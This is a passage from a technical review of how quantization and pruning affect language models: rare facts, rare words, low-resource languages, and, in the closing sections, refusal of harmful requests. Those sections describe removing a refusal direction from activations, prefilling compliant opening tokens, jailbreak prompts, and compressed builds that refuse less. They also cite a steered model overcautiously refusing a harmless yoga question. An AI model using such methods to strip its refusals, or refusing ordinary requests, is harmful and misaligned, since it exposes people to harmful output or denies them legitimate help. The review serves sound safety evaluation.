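The Head-to-Tail figures suggest that this happened often. In at least 34 of the 105 settings, the tail kept a larger share of its accuracy than the head did, even though it lost at least as large a share of its correct answers. Gains on questions the model had previously got wrong probably made up the difference. On PopQA, however, the head usually does worse on both measures, so gains can explain some of the size of that result but not its direction.

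Guessing could explain more of it. PopQA includes questions about an entity's country or sport, which a model can often answer from the name alone, without knowing the entity. Correct answers in the tail may include many such guesses. These guesses would rely on common associations that survive compression well, which would limit how far the tail's score could fall. One result fits this explanation. Llama was about equally accurate on middle and tail questions before compression, but with 5% of its layers removed, it lost 19.1% of its correct tail answers and 38–40% of its correct middle and head answers. If popularity itself made facts fragile, the middle group's loss should have fallen between the other two. Wu and colleagues did not separate easily guessed questions from the rest, so this explanation remains untested.

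How severely a model is compressed affects the size of the effect but probably not its direction. Some of Wu and colleagues' 105 settings reduced accuracy almost to zero, where it means little whether the head or the tail did better. But their mild settings are comparable to Sathyanarayanan and Xu's. Llama lost 22–35% of its correct PopQA answers at the gentlest settings of three methods, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu's models lost roughly a fifth to a third of theirs. Even with standard 4-bit weights, the tail in PopQA did about as well as the head. A gap as large as 45% against 8% should have been visible if the two studies were measuring the same kind of rarity.

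The studies also compressed different things, since one rounded activations and the other changed weights. Sathyanarayanan and Xu partly tested whether this matters by also rounding their models' weights to 4 bits. Trivia losses grew in all four models, and more than doubled in Llama-3.2-3B, from 5.9 to 13.3 percentage points. So rounding weights removes facts too, but the figures above for obscure and well-known answers come from models with only their activations rounded. The result with artificial noise suggests that the size of the disturbance matters more than its source, but it does not cover pruning, which removes weights outright.

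Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct comparison in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, because they used PopQA and its popularity measure but compressed stored parameters much more gently. Some recent models keep part of their knowledge in large lookup tables, from which they fetch a row of numbers for each short sequence of tokens. Removing the table from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reduced its PopQA score from 36.3% to 26.6%, but with the table compressed to about 2 bits per number, the model scored 36.4%.

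Individual answers still changed. Among the questions that the original model got right, compression introduced fewer errors for more popular entities (a coefficient of −0.43, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to −0.12). Wu and colleagues found the reverse on the same collection. A second measure, how often ordinary text called on the least-used table row for each entity, is closer to training frequency than page views are, but it had no clear effect (−0.15, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.17). Since this compression affected only the tables of one model, the result can't settle the effect of compressing the rest of the network. It does show that entities with low popularity by PopQA's measure don't always fare better under compression.

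The remaining conflict most likely comes from how each study defined rarity. Page views count how often people look up an entity, so they reflect how often people might ask about it but are only a rough guide to how often it appeared in training. They also miss obscure facts about famous subjects, which PopQA puts in the head group. Counting how many models know an answer measures something about the fact itself and may better reflect how firmly a typical model stores it. But the count also depends on how hard the question is and whether its official answer is the obvious one.

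Wu and colleagues could test this explanation without compressing any more models. Their three original models answered the same PopQA questions, so they could count how many of the other two answered each question correctly and regroup the losses by that count. If answers that fewer models got right were lost more often within both the head and the tail, the two studies would largely agree. If not, the difference between the studies would have to come from the models or the compression methods. Model size is one possible cause, because Wu and colleagues' models were two to five times larger and may have had more spare capacity.

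### Weakly held answers and weak signals

Studies that measure how confident a model is in its answer agree with each other more than studies that measure popularity. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined quantized copies of two decision models. One of the models, Clef-flash, gave its top answer a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the questions before quantization. Those questions accounted for 86–90% of the decisions that changed in two 4-bit copies, and 98–100% in two 8-bit copies. Where the original was at least 90% confident, the 4-bit copy that differed more from the original changed 11 of 18,125 decisions.

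*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a similar finding by Proskurina and colleagues, that 4-bit quantization lowered confidence in the correct answer most where it was already low. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that quantized models lose the definitions of rare words before those of common ones. It cites another study in which the least confident answers changed three to eleven times as often as confident ones, and suggests that a process that damages uncertain answers would reach rare words first, even with no special effect on them.

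These results seem to conflict with Sathyanarayanan and Xu's finding that a model's own confidence hardly mattered once they knew how many other models shared an answer. The studies may disagree because they measured confidence differently. When a model chooses between a few options, a high probability for one guarantees a wide margin over the rest, but a high average token probability in a written answer doesn't guarantee a wide margin. These studies support the margin account, but none of them counted training examples, so they don't show how often rarity causes a thin margin.

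In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) looked for the same pattern inside the network using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, smaller network that breaks a model's activations into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognizable property of the text. Duan ran the same text through the original and quantized versions of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two versions correlated above 0.9.

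In Gemma, only 51.3% of the features survived rounding the weights to 6 bits, although perplexity rose by 4%. At 7 bits, perplexity improved, but 18.7% of the features fell below the threshold. Most of the affected features had become less accurate without disappearing. The method used one scale for each output of a layer, which is cruder than the practical approach of using one for each small group of weights, so an ordinary 6-bit copy would probably be less damaged.

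The best single predictor of a feature's survival was how strongly it responded at its peak. At 6 bits, only 5% of the features in Gemma's weakest quarter survived, compared with 92% in the strongest quarter. Among features with similar activity levels, those that were active less often were, if anything, more likely to survive, though the measures overlap too much to separate their effects reliably. Duan also cites a 2026 study by Borobia and colleagues, which found that rarely active features survived pruning better than frequently active ones.

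This is evidence against a direct link between rarity and fragility, and it fits the idea that a network can store rare features using little capacity. But it is not a close test of rare facts, because Duan left out any feature that was active on fewer than one token in a thousand, and an obscure person or provincial river is mentioned far less often than that.

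## Rare words and minority languages in quantized models

It is hard to know how often a given fact appeared in a model's training data. Word frequency is easier to estimate, because anyone can count words in a large sample of ordinary text. The count is only a proxy for training frequency, but a closer one than page views. *Saying, Not Knowing* used such counts to check a list of 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite". The median word on the list occurs about once in 4.6 million words of text.

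### Using a word without knowing it

The researchers tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, each at several precisions down to about 2.6 bits per weight. The models were in GGUF, a common format for running open models on home computers. In one test, the model had to write three sentences that included a rare word, and in the other it had to define the word in one sentence. The first test is much easier, because a model can pass by copying the word from the prompt.

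Of the 26 models with a 2.6-bit build, 25 fell into three groups (the figures are relative changes):

| Outcome at about 2.6 bits | Models | Using the word | Defining the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 3, with 3.1–3.8 billion parameters | −98% to −100% | −97% to −100% |
| Loss of meaning | 7, all below 2 billion | −34% to +17% | −20% to −67% |
| Mostly intact | 15, with 2.6–14 billion | −5% to +2% | −14% to +2% |

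The remaining model, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), lost 37% of its uses and 43% of its definitions. The smallest model had no 2.6-bit build, but it lost 47% of its definitions at 3 bits.

We can learn little about rare words from the collapsed builds, because they could do almost nothing. One wrote only strings of digits and fragments of mixed scripts. All three were official files in a public library, with no warning on the download page. The researchers could not tell whether someone had converted the files badly or that much compression breaks the models.

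Granite-4.0-H-1B is the clearest case of lost meaning. At full precision, it defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Its 2.6-bit build described "dirge" as not an official English word and possibly a misspelling of "dire". When asked to use the word, it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe", and on another attempt it wrote about a doctor prescribing a dirge. Every attempt included the word, so a reader who didn't know its meaning would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

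The build format may explain why quantized models can still use a rare word after they lose its meaning. GGUF keeps more precision in the input and output layers than in the layers between them, where a model has to assemble a definition. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in pruned models, which could still use information in the prompt after they had lost facts from memory. *Saying, Not Knowing* did not look inside any of its models, so this explanation is a guess.

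The damage was much milder at 4 bits. The standard 4-bit build caused no significant loss of definitions in any of the models with at least a billion parameters, though two of the three smaller ones lost 8% and 13%.

### Whether rarity is the cause

Small models might simply lose the ability to define things, whatever the word. To check this, the researchers gave the definition test to 11 of the models again, using 100 common words. The median common word occurs about once in 11,000 words of text. These are the changes at 2.6 bits for five of the smaller models:

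| Model | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-700M | +4% | −42% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | −12% | −44% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −8% | −49% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −30% | −61% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −37% | −67% |

All eight models below 2 billion parameters lost a larger share of their rare words than of their common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six. The significance test compared odds, so the result does not depend on measuring loss in relative terms. This makes it stronger evidence than most results from pruned image classifiers.

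Rarity also mattered within the list of rare words. Among the words that Granite-4.0-H-1B defined correctly at full precision, it lost 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third. For LFM2-1.2B, the figures were 51% and 21%. Six of the seven small models with a 2.6-bit build showed a significant trend towards losing more of the rarer words. But the analysis includes only words a model got right before compression, so it has the selection problem described earlier. When the researchers included all 429 words, five of the seven trends went in the same direction, but only two were significant. That version is biased the other way, because a model cannot lose a word it could not define before compression. The study also did not record how confident the models were, so it cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of thin margins.

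Another possible cause is tokenization. A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary built from the most frequent strings of characters. Common words usually get their own token, while rare ones are often split into several. If this splitting made rare words more likely to be lost, models with larger vocabularies should have lost fewer of them. But across the 23 models that had not collapsed, vocabulary size had a rank correlation of only 0.12 with how well definitions survived, compared with 0.72 for the number of parameters. The Qwen2.5 models share one vocabulary, yet the 1.5-billion-parameter version lost 67% of its definitions and the 7-billion-parameter version lost 4%. This is fairly good evidence against vocabulary size as the cause, but the study did not compare split words with whole ones inside the same model.

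The number of parameters a model stores seems to matter more than the number it uses for each token. LFM2-8B-A1B stores 8.3 billion parameters but uses only about 1.5 billion per token. It lost 9% of its definitions, far less than ordinary models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's account of storage limits, in which a model with spare capacity can tolerate coarser weights.

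Two builds of the same model can also differ in how much they lose. At 2.6 bits, Llama-3.2-1B lost 61% of its definitions in one supplier's build and 44% in another's. Perplexity was a poor predictor of these losses. It rose by 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and 48% in Granite-4.0-H-1B, but Qwen lost 4% of its definitions and Granite lost 44%.

### How the researchers checked the marking

A program marked the definitions by looking for acceptable synonyms. It rejects a good definition whose wording is not on its list and accepts a bad one that contains a listed word. The first version looked for one synonym in one exact form, so it would accept "exhausted" but reject "exhaustion". It marked full-precision models correct on only 19–46% of the words. The final version had about seven synonyms or phrases for each word and ignored word endings, which raised the range to 62–94%.

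To measure the remaining errors, the researchers had two AI models grade all 98,409 definitions without seeing which build had written them. The two agreed on 96.2% of the definitions. By the main judge's grades, 64% of the definitions that the program rejected from small models at full precision were correct, compared with 26% at 2.6 bits. The share of definitions the program accepted that were wrong rose from 5% to 21% after compression.

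These errors could have created or hidden a loss, so the researchers recalculated the results using the AI judge's grades. The loss grew for four of the eight small models and shrank for the other four, never by more than 8 percentage points. One author also checked 65 definitions against dictionaries, without knowing how the program had marked them, and agreed with each AI judge on 62. The sample is small, but the main effect is large enough that marking errors are unlikely to have produced it.

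The sentence test used a cruder check that tested only whether the word appeared, so a sentence that misused it, such as one about taking a dirge through Europe, still passed. Qwen2.5-0.5B's score rose by 17% at 2.6 bits, partly because the model had begun to repeat the word mechanically.

### Languages with little training text

A language can be rare in the training data even if its speakers use the model often. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, pointed out that places with little training text in the local language often have little computing power too. People there have the most reason to use compressed models, though compression may also harm them the most.

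Researchers trained separate models to translate from English into German, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, and pruned them gradually during training. When each language had 200,000 sentence pairs, quality on common sentences declined at a similar rate in all four. At 90% sparsity and above, it declined faster on randomly chosen sentences than on common ones. Yet people rated translations from models at 90% sparsity about as highly as those from unpruned models, and the pruned models did better on unfamiliar kinds of text. Some of what pruning removes is evidently of little use. In the German model, it erased much of what the network had memorized from training sentences with rare words, but the model's translations of new sentences with rare words hardly changed.

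*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of quantized multilingual chat models. It covered four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters and up to 23 languages. The models' developers had not published how much text they used in each language, so the researchers estimated it from mC4, a large public collection of web text. The last two columns below give the average relative change on an exam, on translation, and on a test of replying in the right language.

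| Language | Text in mC4 | 103B model, simple 4-bit | 35B model, 4-bit with grouped scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 433 GB | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| German | 347 GB | −0.6% | −1.1% |
| French | 318 GB | −0.8% | −0.3% |
| Japanese | 164 GB | −1.4% | −2.3% |
| Italian | 162 GB | −1.2% | −0.1% |
| Portuguese | 146 GB | −0.8% | −0.6% |
| Arabic | 57 GB | −1.0% | −1.1% |
| Chinese | 39 GB | −2.3% | −1.3% |
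| Korean | 26 GB | −2.9% | −1.4% |

In the 103-billion-parameter model with simple 4-bit rounding, the amount of text in each language accounted for 63% of the variation in loss between languages, compared with 24% at 8 bits. Languages in non-Latin scripts also lost more on average (1.9% versus 0.7%), but the three languages with the least text all use non-Latin scripts, so these averages cannot separate the effect of script from that of having little text. Japanese and Italian are a fairer comparison because they have almost the same amount of text. They lost similar amounts in the larger model, but Japanese lost far more in the smaller one, so the evidence that script matters is mixed.

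The study is best known for finding that 4-bit quantization of the 103-billion-parameter model lowered its performance in Japanese by 1.7% on automatic tests but by 16.0% in human evaluation. The two figures use different units. The judges compared replies from the original and quantized models to 150 difficult prompts, and Marchisio and colleagues reported the result as a percentage change from an even split. A 16% drop means that the judges preferred the quantized model in 42% of pairs instead of 50%, a difference of only about two standard errors with 150 prompts.

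The human judgements do not show that non-Latin scripts suffer more, either. In those judgements, French fell by 16.6%, compared with 0.3% on the automatic tests, while Korean and Spanish each fell by 4.6%. On an easier set of prompts, the Japanese judges slightly preferred the quantized model. The comparison is still a good reason to doubt automatic tests that show only small losses, in French as much as in Japanese.

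All these languages have a lot of text compared with most of the world's languages. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) included languages with less text, testing five models on translation between English and 55 languages or regional varieties. They scored the results with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. When translating from English, Llama-3.3-70B lost at most 2.5 points at 4 bits in any of the six languages they report in detail. With a 2-bit GGUF build, it lost 1.2 points in French, 1.4 in Japanese, 2.0 in Bengali, 4.4 in Malayalam and 8.8 in Zulu.

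Script cannot be the main reason for this order, because Zulu uses the Latin alphabet and Japanese does not. The amount of training text fits the order better. Marie and Fujita warn that a COMET point does not mean the same thing in every language, so the comparison is rough. Floor effects can also reverse the order. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, could barely translate into Zulu before quantization, and its score rose from 27.3 to 31.2 at 2 bits.

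### When the calibration sample leaves a language out

Calibration samples are usually in English, so performance in other languages might suffer as it did for Welsh in the earlier example. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) tested this in *Calibrating Beyond English* on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They changed the language of the sample and kept its length fixed.

The main comparison was between two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error rounding causes on a sample of text. If the sample is English, GPTQ cancels the errors that matter in English. AWQ protects the weights that receive the largest activations. These were largely the same weights in every language, so the sample's language made little difference to AWQ.

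The table below gives the rise in Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity over the uncompressed model, calculated from their scores on Wikipedia text.

| Language | Plain rounding | GPTQ, English sample | GPTQ, ten-language sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| French | 11% | 17% | 9% |
| Chinese | 16% | 29% | 13% |
| Swahili | 20% | 34% | 11% |
| Xhosa | 22% | 29% | 12% |
| Yoruba | 24% | 28% | 12% |
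| Zulu | 27% | 33% | 13% |
| Sotho | 32% | 62% | 18% |
| Igbo | 33% | 66% | 27% |
| Hausa | 42% | 73% | 30% |

All seven African languages lost more performance than English even with plain rounding, which uses no calibration sample and so can't favour a language through the choice of one. GPTQ widened the gap when calibrated on an English sample, but using a mixed sample closed most of it without reducing performance in English.

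By a rough estimate from these figures, leaving the African languages out of the sample doubled a disadvantage they already had. The extra damage to these languages under plain rounding averaged about half of that under GPTQ with an English sample, ranging from a third for Swahili to 70% for Zulu. Damage here is measured as added prediction error per token (the logarithm of the rise in perplexity). The estimate treats plain rounding and GPTQ as comparable apart from the sample, which is only approximately true.

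Including a language in the calibration sample doesn't guarantee that the quantized model will do well in it. GPTQ did worse with a Swahili sample than with an English one in every language, including Swahili. Chimoto and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of activations their Swahili text produced. Accuracy also improved much less than perplexity. On a multilingual exam, GPTQ's average rose from 48.9% with the English sample to 50.2% with the ten-language one, with a standard error of about one point on each score.

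Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, found the same mismatch when trying to repair quantization damage. In models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, 3-bit GPTQ raised perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Adding a small set of corrections for each language recovered 70–83% of the lost perplexity in languages with non-Latin scripts, but only 17–28% of the lost accuracy.

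Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*. They made GGUF builds of Llama 3.3 70B at roughly 4, 3 and 2 bits, using sample text in English, Norwegian or Malayalam, and tested them on questions in English and Norwegian. The sample's language made no statistically significant difference once they allowed for the number of comparisons.

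The experiment does not fully support the title. It compares builds made with different samples, and does not test whether Norwegian lost more than English in all of them. Norwegian is also closely related to English and uses the same alphabet, and Malayalam appeared in a sample but not in the questions. An AI model translated the Norwegian and Malayalam samples from the English one, so they may have been less varied than ordinary text in those languages. A 70-billion-parameter model also has more spare capacity than the models in which Chimoto and colleagues found large effects.

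The quantization method probably explains some of the difference too. GGUF builds use the sample to decide which weights to round most carefully, but unlike GPTQ, they do not adjust the other weights to suit it. Marie and Fujita tested this kind of build on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with sample text in English or Bengali. At 4 bits, the choice of sample made no difference to translation from English into Bengali. At 2 bits, the score fell from 75.6 to 44.9 with the English sample and to 48.0 with the Bengali one, so the Bengali sample reduced the loss by about a tenth. The French score, which started at 77.7, fell only about 4 points with either sample.

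Their results for translation into English are too erratic to be useful. At 2 bits, the Bengali sample gave a score 0.8 points lower than the English one, although they describe this as a gain in the text. Both 4-bit builds also scored several points below the 2-bit ones, probably because of noise from single runs.

### Scarce data, scripts and tokens

Losses that the choice of calibration sample doesn't explain could come from low training frequency, the script, or how the tokenizer splits the language. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) used a 4-bit method that needs no sample text, so calibration can't explain its results. On a ten-option exam, Gemma 4 E4B lost 4.3 percentage points in English, 3.9 in Hindi, 7.1 in Swahili and 11.4 in Arabic. Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, again lost more than Hindi, which uses Devanagari.

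The Arabic result is harder to explain. The smaller Gemma 4 E2B lost only 0.7 points in Arabic, and Qwen 3.5 4B lost 2.7. If a language's scarcity or script determined how much accuracy it lost, the ranking of languages by loss should be more stable across models. Soualhi suggests that the differences come from each model's tokenizer and mix of training data, but did not measure either. Some scores are also unusable. For example, Qwen 3.5 2B got 1.0% in Hindi before compression, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so it was evidently failing to answer in the required form.

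Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, identified one way tokenization and rarity can combine. A model's output layer has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by multiplying that row by the model's final activations, and under greedy decoding the model outputs the token with the highest score. Tokens that seldom appear in training can end up with nearly identical rows. Suppose two tokens have the rows (0.31, 0.12) and (0.29, 0.09), and quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. Both rows become (0.3, 0.1), so the two tokens always get the same score and neither can score higher than all the others.

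When Pappalardo rounded the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to 8 bits, 550 of its 2,550 Thai tokens became impossible to choose, compared with 12 of 94,739 Latin ones. No Russian or Korean tokens were affected, so a non-Latin script alone did not cause the problem. The rows of weights for Thai tokens had unusually small magnitudes, a sign that the training data contained little Thai.

The practical harm is uncertain. The model's accuracy on a reading test in Thai did not fall, but the test was multiple choice, so the model did not have to write any Thai. The model may be able to spell some of the missing tokens with smaller ones. Many builds avoid the problem by keeping the output layer at higher precision, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the same model lost no further tokens at 8 bits.

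Script alone is therefore the weakest of the three explanations, since performance also fell in Zulu, Hausa and Swahili, which were written in the Latin alphabet. Training frequency and tokenization are much harder to separate, because tokenizers build their vocabularies from text with the same imbalance between languages. Ahia and colleagues found that performance declined at similar rates in four languages with equal data and equally large vocabularies. This favours training frequency, but they used small translation models that each learned only one language pair. A better test would train several multilingual models with the same tokenizer, vary only the share of text in one language, and compress them all in the same way.

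## Refusal of harmful requests in compressed chat models

After pre-training, developers deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests, using plenty of examples, but most users seldom ask for anything a model should decline. Minority languages are nearly the opposite case, since they are scarce in the training data even if their speakers use a model heavily.

Compression could damage refusal selectively. Calibration samples usually consist of web text, which probably contains few refusals, so a method that relies on them may fail to preserve weights that refusal depends on. Refusal might also be easy to erase because developers add it last. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, point out that quantization changes a model's weights more than light fine-tuning does.

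Rounding erases some small changes and enlarges others. Suppose the permitted values are 0.10 apart and post-training raised a weight by 0.01. Nine times out of ten, the weight rounds to the same value as it would have before post-training, and one time in ten it rounds to the next value up, a change of 0.10. Over many such weights, the average change is still 0.01. Rounding therefore adds noise to the effects of post-training, but there is no obvious reason for it to return a model to its pre-trained state.

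If compression removes rarely used behaviours first, most models under most compression methods should start complying with harmful requests while their ordinary skills are still intact. Models that refuse more often after compression would be evidence against the hypothesis.

### One direction and a few opening words

Refusal has an unusually simple mechanism. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues recorded a model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then took the difference between the two averages, which gives a direction in the space of activations. When they removed the part of the activations along this direction, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added more of it, the model refused harmless requests, and in one case declined to list the health benefits of yoga,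 saying that yoga could be dangerous. They found such a direction in all 13 chat models they tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters.

Models also refuse questions with missing information and tasks beyond their abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction in the model's activations for each of 11 sets of prompts, including these and harmful requests. The directions typically had a similarity of 0.4–0.6, where 1 means identical. Pushing the activations along any of them made the model refuse more prompts of every kind. However, after the direction for harmful requests was erased, the model still refused roughly 30–50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. Joad and colleagues describe a core of features common to all refusals and a long tail of specialised ones. Compression might damage the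 specialised features first, but most experiments on compressed models have tested only harmful requests.

The first few words of a reply largely determine whether it is a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies to 330 harmful instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pre-trained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share fell to 2.1%. Post-training had mainly changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models in the same way.

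Mild compression should leave refusals of blatantly harmful requests in place, because the words that begin a refusal are probably much more likely than the alternatives. When a request is borderline, a small disturbance could change the first word of the reply, and with it the rest, turning a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

### Builds that kept their quality but refused less

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that compression removes refusal selectively. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in GGUF builds at up to seven levels of precision and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. In nine builds, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12–68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed within two points of the original or improved. The quality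 column below uses BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning.

| Model | Build | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
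| Llama 3.2 1B | 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of these are AWQ or GPTQ builds, and Kadadekar tested only 11 builds in those two formats. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF format, changed refusal rates far less. When an AI judge decided what counted as a refusal, the rate changed by no more than 3 points in any of the six Q4_K_M builds, compared with up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. Kadadekar still rejected one of the Q4_K_M builds after the full set of safety checks.

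How the refusals failed fits Qi and colleagues' account. Builds that refused less had lost their stock opening phrases and began refusals in more varied ways, with a correlation of −0.78 between the increase in variety and the change in refusal. A warning score based on such signs flagged all nine builds and one borderline case, though Kadadekar had tuned it on the same builds.

The refusal direction's similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had stopped refusing harmful requests. Similarity doesn't capture how strongly the activations point in that direction, so the signal could have weakened without lowering the score.

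These results call for caution because no person checked the labels, although a second AI judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 items and put each of the nine builds in the same category. The measured refusal rate can also depend heavily on how refusals are counted. For the Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B, a search for typical refusal phrases and the AI judge gave rates 65 percentage points apart.

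The quality gains are also odd. Rounding the weights of Llama 3.2 1B should not improve its answers by 8 points, so something else may have changed. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in others. If the programs formatted requests differently, that could have affected both quality and refusal, but this is speculation.

### Results that depend on the model and the test

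Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, put 1,067 sensitive questions to quantized copies of two models. An AI judge, which agreed with human raters 92% of the time, counted the safe replies:

| Build | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
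| 4-bit QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| 2-bit QuIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The number of bits did not determine the ranking either, since Llama was safer with 2-bit AQLM than with 4-bit QuIP#. All the 2-bit builds were less safe than the originals, and they also had other problems. Human raters judged 13.5% of replies from Llama's 2-bit QuIP# build unsafe, up from 7.4%, and 6.3% gibberish or repetitive, up from 0.7%. Gibberish and repetition therefore accounted for nearly half of the fall in safe replies.

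A multiple-choice safety exam would have been a poor substitute for this test. A copy of Llama without its refusal direction scored 73.9% on such an exam, the same as the original, although only 63.3% of its written replies were safe. The exam measures whether a model can recognise unsafe conduct, and a model can keep that ability after losing its tendency to refuse.

Chen and colleagues report a much larger effect, but their comparison mixes different test settings. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests under ordinary settings, while its 4-bit AWQ build complied with 42.4% in a test that varied how randomly the model chose its words. Under identical settings, the original complied with 18–30% of the requests and the 4-bit build with 30–42%, an increase of 4.5 to 17.3 points depending on the setting.

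Even this smaller increase is hard to attribute to rounding. The 8-bit build was nearly as bad as the 4-bit one, with increases of 3.4 to 15.9 points. An 8-bit scheme has about 17 times as many steps over the same range, so its rounding errors should be about 17 times smaller. If rounding caused the damage, 8-bit storage should have prevented most of it. Gemma-7B's compliance in one setting also rose by nearly the same amount in both builds, from 9.4% to 15.2% at 4 bits and 15.1% at 8 bits.

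The other three methods that Chen and colleagues tested also fine-tune the model, and earlier work cited by Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. With QLoRA, one of these methods, Llama complied with 42.3% of the harmful requests at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8, so fine-tuning probably caused most of the loss of refusal. Precision clearly mattered more below 4 bits. With AQLM, compliance rose from 18.5% at 4 bits to 28.6% at 3 and 40.1% at 2.

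### Two models that changed in opposite directions

Kaya tested three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters under two conditions. With a forced start, the experimenter supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request, and the model wrote the rest. With a free start, the model received a jailbreak prompt, one written to get around its safety training, and began the reply itself. The table shows how much more or less often the 4-bit builds complied than the originals:

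| Change in compliance (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only Qwen2.5-3B's +6.2 and Llama's −10.3 were statistically significant. Llama complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts before quantization and 34.8% afterwards.

Llama also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. Qwen3-4B refused 8.6 percentage points fewer of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks. It also complied 3.8 points more often on a separate set of unsafe requests, so it may have become slightly more compliant, although neither main test detected this.

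The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is uncertain. The 6.2-point figure comes from an AI judge, whereas Kaya's own labels, made without knowing which build wrote each reply, gave 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). The two labellers often disagreed about replies that had only begun to comply when the test cut them off after 128 tokens.

Kaya's 8-bit builds show how much of this could be ordinary instability. In the forced-start test, their overall compliance rates changed by only 0.7 to 1.2 points, in no consistent direction. At 4 bits, churn roughly doubled, and the shifts in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama were clearly larger than the 8-bit changes.

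### Why the shifts belong to particular builds

A change of 10 points could mean that any disturbance of this size makes Llama more cautious, or that the errors in this particular build happened to push it that way. To distinguish these explanations, Kaya made artificial builds by altering the rounding error. In the earlier rounding example, the four weights changed by 0, +0.02, −0.04 and +0.02. Adding different versions of those errors to the original weights gives:

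| Original | Real rounding | Mirrored error | Half the error | Shuffled errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 | −0.32 |
| 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The mirrored error is as large as the real one but moves every weight the opposite way. Shuffling keeps the same errors and assigns them to different weights. Kaya made three shuffled builds of each model and three more with bell-curve noise of the same overall size. The results, again as changes in compliance, were:

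| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random errors, on average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| The real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

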